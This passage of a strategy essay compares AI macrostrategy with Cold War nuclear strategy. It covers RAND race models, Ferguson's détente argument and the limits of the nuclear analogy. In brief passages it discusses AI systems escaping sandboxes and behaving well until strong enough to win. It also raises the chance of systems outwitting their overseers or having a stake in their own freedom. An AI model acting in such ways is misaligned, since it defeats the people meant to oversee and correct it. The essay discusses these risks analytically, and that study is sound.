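RAND researchers have also used game theory to study whether the United States and China are bound to race. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, each country chooses careful or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a chance x, less than one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Accelerating is then the better choice whatever the other country does when

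(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20 percent. This gain is then 24. The table shows one country's payoffs when the shared danger is small and when it is large.

| | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates and its rival is careful | 74 | 44 |
| It is careful and its rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |
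| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

When the cost is 10, both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 40, each prefers to be careful if the other is, but still prefers to accelerate if the other does. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Agreement is then possible, but each country needs convincing evidence that the other is holding back.

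Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion, arguing that supporters of a race overstate the benefits of winning and understate the danger. They add that racing can be self-fulfilling, since a country that starts to race gives its rival a reason to do the same.

In the RAND model, if a threat of sabotage held back accelerated projects enough to raise the careful country's chance of finishing first from 20 to 40 percent, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 24 to 8. Even a shared danger of 10 would then make mutual care possible. However, the model leaves out the risk that sabotage starts a war. In the simplest model in Root's RAND paper, the United States and China would do best by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other, which is the behaviour that MAIM's supporters hope to use as a threat.

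In a version with repeated rounds, Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier while AGI seems far away, because the ordinary benefits of careful development then count for more. In the case with the small shared danger, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 14. If there is a 90 percent chance that AGI will not arrive in a given round, each round of careful development needs to be worth only about 1.6 more than a round of accelerating alone for restraint to hold. If the chance is 50 percent, it needs to be worth 14 more. Governments may therefore find an agreement hardest to keep when AGI seems close, which is when they most want one.

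This assumes that exactly one country reaches AGI first and that both countries see the same dangers and rewards. Nobody knows c, and a government that thinks c is small will race even if c is large. The formula is useful mainly for showing which beliefs would have to change for governments not to race.

### The case for détente

The historian Niall Ferguson calls for a new détente based on AI arms control and wants negotiations to start soon (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, working paper, Hoover Institution, Stanford, 2026). He takes the idea from the years after the Cuban missile crisis, when the superpowers began to limit nuclear tests and later their arsenals.

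Ferguson worries most about a pre-emptive move by China. In spring 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos could find serious flaws in widely used software, and the company expected others to match it within six to eighteen months. Ferguson compares this lead to the American atomic monopoly of 1945–49. He thinks China might respond by taking control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it the factories that make nearly all of the most advanced chips. It might not need to invade, because it could start by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to resist.

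A Chinese move against Taiwan would sabotage the chip supply, which Hendrycks and Khoja list among the weaknesses of AI projects. It would also be hard to place on any agreed escalation ladder, since Beijing claims Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI.

Ferguson's comparisons to détente and to the American nuclear monopoly support different conclusions. Détente came after the Soviet Union had built a large arsenal and both governments had been badly frightened. During the American monopoly, negotiations over the Baruch Plan failed because neither side would take the first risk. If 2026 resembles the late 1940s, the leader has little reason to give up its advantage and the follower has little reason to accept inspections that would preserve it. In May 2026, Anthropic was urging Washington to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Ferguson may still be right that détente is needed, but his analogy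 suggests it will be hard to achieve before a crisis or until the two sides are closer to parity.

### A maturing field or a missing theory?

This debate shows signs of maturity. Critics raised specific objections to MAIM, its defenders replied within months and clarified the proposal, and some critics then wrote alternatives. Borrowing ideas from another field is also not a weakness in itself. Schelling took much of his idea of stability from Keynesian economics, and it became useful once strategists applied it to particular weapons.

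AI strategists have not yet done much of that second step. They have published little analysis of how long an attack would delay a project, what protection would cost, or how often a spy would misjudge a rival's progress. Such estimates would be the equivalent of the ranges and runway costs in R-266. Without them, writers can choose whichever nuclear precedent suits their expectations. Predd and colleagues describe the wider debate over AGI strategy as polarised and in need of concrete proposals.

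AI strategists who start from the same nuclear history disagree about whether a country's most important data centres should be hard or easy to destroy. This disagreement is the best evidence that AI strategy lacks a theory. By 1960, most nuclear strategists agreed that a deterrent should be able to survive an attack, though they were still arguing about how many weapons a country needed.

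## Which differences between nuclear weapons and AI limit the comparison?

AI strategists may lack a settled theory simply because their field is young. But AI may also be a harder subject for theory than nuclear weapons were, in which case the pace of nuclear strategy would be a poor guide to the pace of AI strategy. The important differences here are those that affect how many problems strategists face, how long they have to work on them and what evidence they can get. Many of the usual contrasts are less helpful. Plutonium's radioactivity, for example, matters a great deal to inspectors but has little bearing on when theorists will run out of ideas.

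### A subject that keeps changing

By the early 1960s the hydrogen bomb, the missile silo and the missile submarine all existed. Later missiles were more accurate and carried more warheads, which changed the results of the strategists' calculations, sometimes drastically. But the strategists were still asking whether one side could destroy the other's weapons before they were fired, so a good theory of that problem stayed useful for decades.

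AI has not stabilized in this way. In 2014 Bostrom wrote mainly about a project whose system would improve itself until it could dominate the world. Strategists must now also consider models that anyone can download and companies that use AI for much of their own research. The choice of nuclear comparison has changed too. In the literature review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found that early studies often compared AI with the nuclear situation of the 1940s, while more recent ones draw on later treaties and inspection agencies. Hatz suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

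New kinds of AI system can raise questions that nobody had a reason to ask before, which makes a plateau in AI macrostrategy less likely. But a concept can outlast the technology that inspired it. R-266's advice on defending bombers was out of date within a few years, but the idea of a second strike wasn't. Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage is older than today's language models, yet it is still central to the dispute over MAIM. Cyber strategists have also added few concepts despite constant technical change.

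### How much time do strategists have?

The main developments of the early nuclear age came three to five years apart. The United States used the atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The first hydrogen bomb followed in 1952, the Soviet long-range missile in 1957 and the American missile submarine in 1960. These gaps left time for a study like R-266, which took about three years, and for engineers to design silos afterwards.

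The RAND essay *Time Allowed for Adaptation in Nuclear Strategy—That Won't Hold for AGI* suggests that the United States and its rivals may have to deliberately build a security architecture that preserves the freedom of action they took for granted in the nuclear era. McNamara's switch from sparing cities to assured destruction shows why that freedom mattered. His first policy didn't work, but he was able to replace it because nothing irreversible had happened in the meantime.

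Suppose a study takes three years and is useful until the next big change in technology. If changes come four years apart, a study that starts just after one of them will be useful for a year. If they come every year, it will be out of date before it is finished. Strategists could respond with faster and rougher studies, or look for policies that don't depend on knowing what comes next.

RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter on AI research. The government would develop ways to see what AI systems exist at home and abroad, build technology to verify agreements that have not yet been negotiated, and write emergency plans. Nuclear powers had decades to develop their verification methods.

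Other writers on defence share RAND's worry. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that AI is changing so fast that governments must respond at a speed they have not seen before and are not prepared for. In the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026), the editors say that even nuclear deterrence can no longer rely on the world changing slowly enough for deliberate adaptation.

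They may be underestimating how slowly institutions and economies change. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, a Modern War Institute essay on AI and nuclear deterrence, cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and argues, like *AI as Normal Technology*, that adoption will be slow. Defenders can also use AI to adapt faster. If AI improves the search for missile submarines, for example, it may also control underwater drones that imitate them.

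Having less time could make a plateau more or less likely. Frequent shocks create new problems to study, but people in a hurry tend to reuse the concepts they already have. MAIM's supporters, for example, started from mutual assured destruction, although their plan works quite differently. A field could therefore be very busy for ten years and still add few core concepts.

### Tests and incidents

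Nuclear strategists could not learn much from the absence of nuclear war. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year since the first Soviet test, the chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without one would have been 46 percent. With a yearly chance of 0.1 percent, it would have been 93 percent. A peaceful record is only about twice as likely in the second case, so we can't infer from it with any confidence which figure is right.

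Developers can test an AI system thousands of times. In 5,000 trials, a fault with a 1 percent rate should appear about fifty times and one with a 0.1 percent rate about five times, so developers can easily tell the two apart. They also learn from accidents. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping from sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.

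Nuclear strategists had to wait for governments to open their archives, whereas AI strategists can get new evidence every month. This is probably the best reason to expect AI strategists to keep making discoveries after they have learned what they can by deduction.

But the tests are on existing systems, under conditions the developers chose. Bostrom warns that a system might behave well until it was strong enough to win, and this warning applies however many trials succeed. Gunitsky, a political scientist, adds that there are no past cases from which to calculate the chance of human extinction. Much like cyber strategists, AI strategists thus have plenty of evidence about small failures and none about the largest one. Such evidence can keep a field productive without settling its main dispute.

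### Systems with aims of their own

The Modern War Institute essay notes that an advanced AI system might have a will of its own, whereas even the doomsday device, one of the worst fears of the Cold War, was a simple object. Nuclear security means controlling people through locks, orders and treaties, but AI safety also involves controlling a system that might outwit the people in charge of it.

Two governments have one relationship to manage. If each also has an AI system with its own aims, there are four parties and six relationships, including one between the two AI systems. Golden-age theory mainly covers the relationship between the governments. To apply the condition p × D > G to an AI system, a strategist would need to know the system's aims and what it would count as damage. It is also unclear how such a system could make a promise that others would believe, especially if its owner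 can alter it the next day.

Some of the new problems come from combining old ones. Armed forces have always tried to deceive each other's sensors, but the Modern War Institute essay warns that if an AI system helps run a country's nuclear forces, a flood of false data might damage the safeguards that keep the system obedient. A country trying to hide its submarines could then make its rival's AI more dangerous to everyone. The essay suggests that governments might come to treat some kinds of interference as off limits. Schelling would have recognised the rivals' shared interest in such limits, but he had no reason to ask whether deceiving a weapon could change its goals.

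If AI systems become parties to a conflict, the field is much less likely to plateau, because it will need a theory of how they bargain. But they could turn out to have no stable aims beyond their instructions and so never become parties, in which case the old theory would need less revision. Research on command and control would help in either case, since it already deals with officers who disobey or misunderstand their orders.

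### Companies instead of governments

Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments owned nuclear weapons from the start. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of these companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Each makes decisions that could harm millions of people, though the harm from an AI model would come later, when someone misuses it. Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy helps to the extent that it draws attention to this concentration of power. But nuclear history has no equivalent to the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve.

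The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training. Suppose each developer of a dangerous model independently has a 5 percent chance of releasing it openly. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent with two developers and about 40 percent with ten. Deterring each developer separately would be very different from keeping the peace between two governments.

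AI has more owners than nuclear weapons did, which probably makes a plateau in strategy less likely. The golden-age strategists used up the questions that interested one government, whereas companies, their customers and several governments will ask different ones. AI strategists could also borrow from economics, which has long studied competition between firms. However, governments may take over AI development. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first, and in early 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". If each leading country ended up with one state project, the situation would look more like the Cold War and the older theory would fit better.

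### Many uses and disputed risks

AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses throughout the economy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is not itself a weapon, and that most of its uses will probably be commercial or will support military decisions without firing weapons. A strategist who wants to limit dangerous AI therefore has to consider medicine, jobs and economic growth as well as war, and the field is unlikely to run out of questions about all of these at once.

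The breadth also makes it harder to agree on what the problem is. Hiroshima left no doubt about what an atomic bomb did to a city. When the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the air, though some senior officials in Washington still needed persuading. Superintelligence may arrive without leaving such evidence, and people may keep disputing whether it has arrived.

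Gunitsky lists some of the probabilities of AI destroying humanity that circulated in September 2026. Anthropic's head of alignment science said 10 percent, and people quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20 percent and Amodei at 10–25. Gunitsky thinks these are expressions of personal confidence that give an illusion of precision. (Rapoport made a similar complaint about nuclear strategists in 1964.)

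Estimates of the risk still affect the advice. Suppose a delay would halve the risk, but is worthwhile only if the risk falls by at least two percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should oppose the delay, and someone who puts it at 20 percent should support it. They can state this disagreement with the concepts they already have, so on questions like this AI strategy could stop developing new concepts long before its experts agree. A broad field can also become narrow, as Baldwin thought security studies did.

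### Could AI do the research itself?

AI systems might do much of the future work on AI strategy, whereas nuclear weapons could not help develop nuclear strategy. There seems to be no good published test of whether AI systems can do this work well, and the evidence as of 2026 is mostly about related tasks. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon is adopting AI for planning and intelligence analysis, and has used it to support operations in Iran. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated international crises. That result is a reason to be careful about taking a model's advice in a crisis. It is weaker evidence about how well models would do strategy research, which involves explaining why some moves are bad rather than choosing one.

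AI could bring on a plateau sooner by using up the available ideas faster. If each new core concept takes twice as much work to find as the one before, a hundredfold increase in total work would produce only six or seven more. That would still be a remarkable gain for a field that has produced perhaps two since 2014, but progress would soon slow again. The gain would be smaller if the field is short of evidence rather than clever people, unless AI also helped run experiments or search archives.

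Other strategists would also have trouble judging the results, because nobody can quickly check a claim about what Chinese leaders will do in a crisis the way a mathematician can check a proof. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, expects AI to cause a crisis of overconfidence in nuclear affairs. AI strategy has the further problem that an AI system advising on how much freedom to give AI systems may have a stake in the answer. RAND depended on the Air Force, but the weapons it studied had no part in producing its analysis.

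### What the two fields still share

Despite these differences, the two fields use similar methods. Much of AI strategy, including Root's models of the race to AGI, is still deduction from a few assumptions. If such deduction stops producing new ideas after a decade or two, as it seems to have done for deterrence, this part of AI strategy should slow down too.

AI macrostrategy also has few experts. Gunitsky has seen almost nobody in political science ask how a threat to the whole human species would affect world politics. A small field can lose momentum when a few people change jobs, though it may also have obvious discoveries left to make because so few people have looked.

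Secrecy slows both fields by keeping evidence from outsiders, and it may not keep the technology from rivals. Hatz describes a study in which the philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies had obtained key ideas from the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. Ord concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a powerful system, because their rivals would be close behind, leaving little time. Other researchers in Hatz's review think secrecy also harms deliberation inside an organisation.

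Both fields depend on a few patrons, which for AI strategy include the donors behind RAND's work on AGI. If a few of them lost interest, work on AI strategy could slow down while there were still good ideas to pursue, as happened with nuclear strategy in the 1970s.

### Does the comparison need a close match?

Hatz's review is the most systematic study of how researchers use the nuclear analogy. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that drew on nuclear history or theory to learn something about governing AI. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case, as well as those that made no recommendations. Searching reference lists brought the total to 43 works, which dealt with the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

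Critics say nuclear weapons and AI are too different for nuclear policies to work for AI. Hatz largely accepts the differences but argues that the analogy has uses that don't require a close match. The analogy supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help people describe a new rivalry precisely, including what is new about it. It also offers warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered giving an international body control of atomic energy.

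Stafford and colleagues (2022) combined the theory of nuclear arms races with the economics of patent races and reached a result that nuclear theory alone would not have produced. They found that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

The review can't show how often the analogy misleads people, because Hatz selected works that set out to learn from it and left out those that only discussed its merits. The analogy's critics don't reject it completely. AI Frontiers objects mainly to copying non-proliferation policy, which relied on controlling scarce materials such as plutonium. Computing power is the nearest equivalent in AI, but chips are harder to detect, and controlling them does little about a model people can already download.

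A critic of the nuclear analogy could therefore be right about policy while Hatz is right about research. Using the analogy to forecast a plateau is harder to justify than any of the three uses Hatz defends. A concept or a warning can be helpful even if the two cases differ, because people can check whether it fits before they act on it. But the claim that AI strategy will slow down after about twenty years because nuclear strategy did depends on both fields slowing for the same reasons. Both rely on deduction, which partly supports the claim. The steady supply of test results and the possibility of AI systems with their own aims weaken it, since nuclear strategists had neither.
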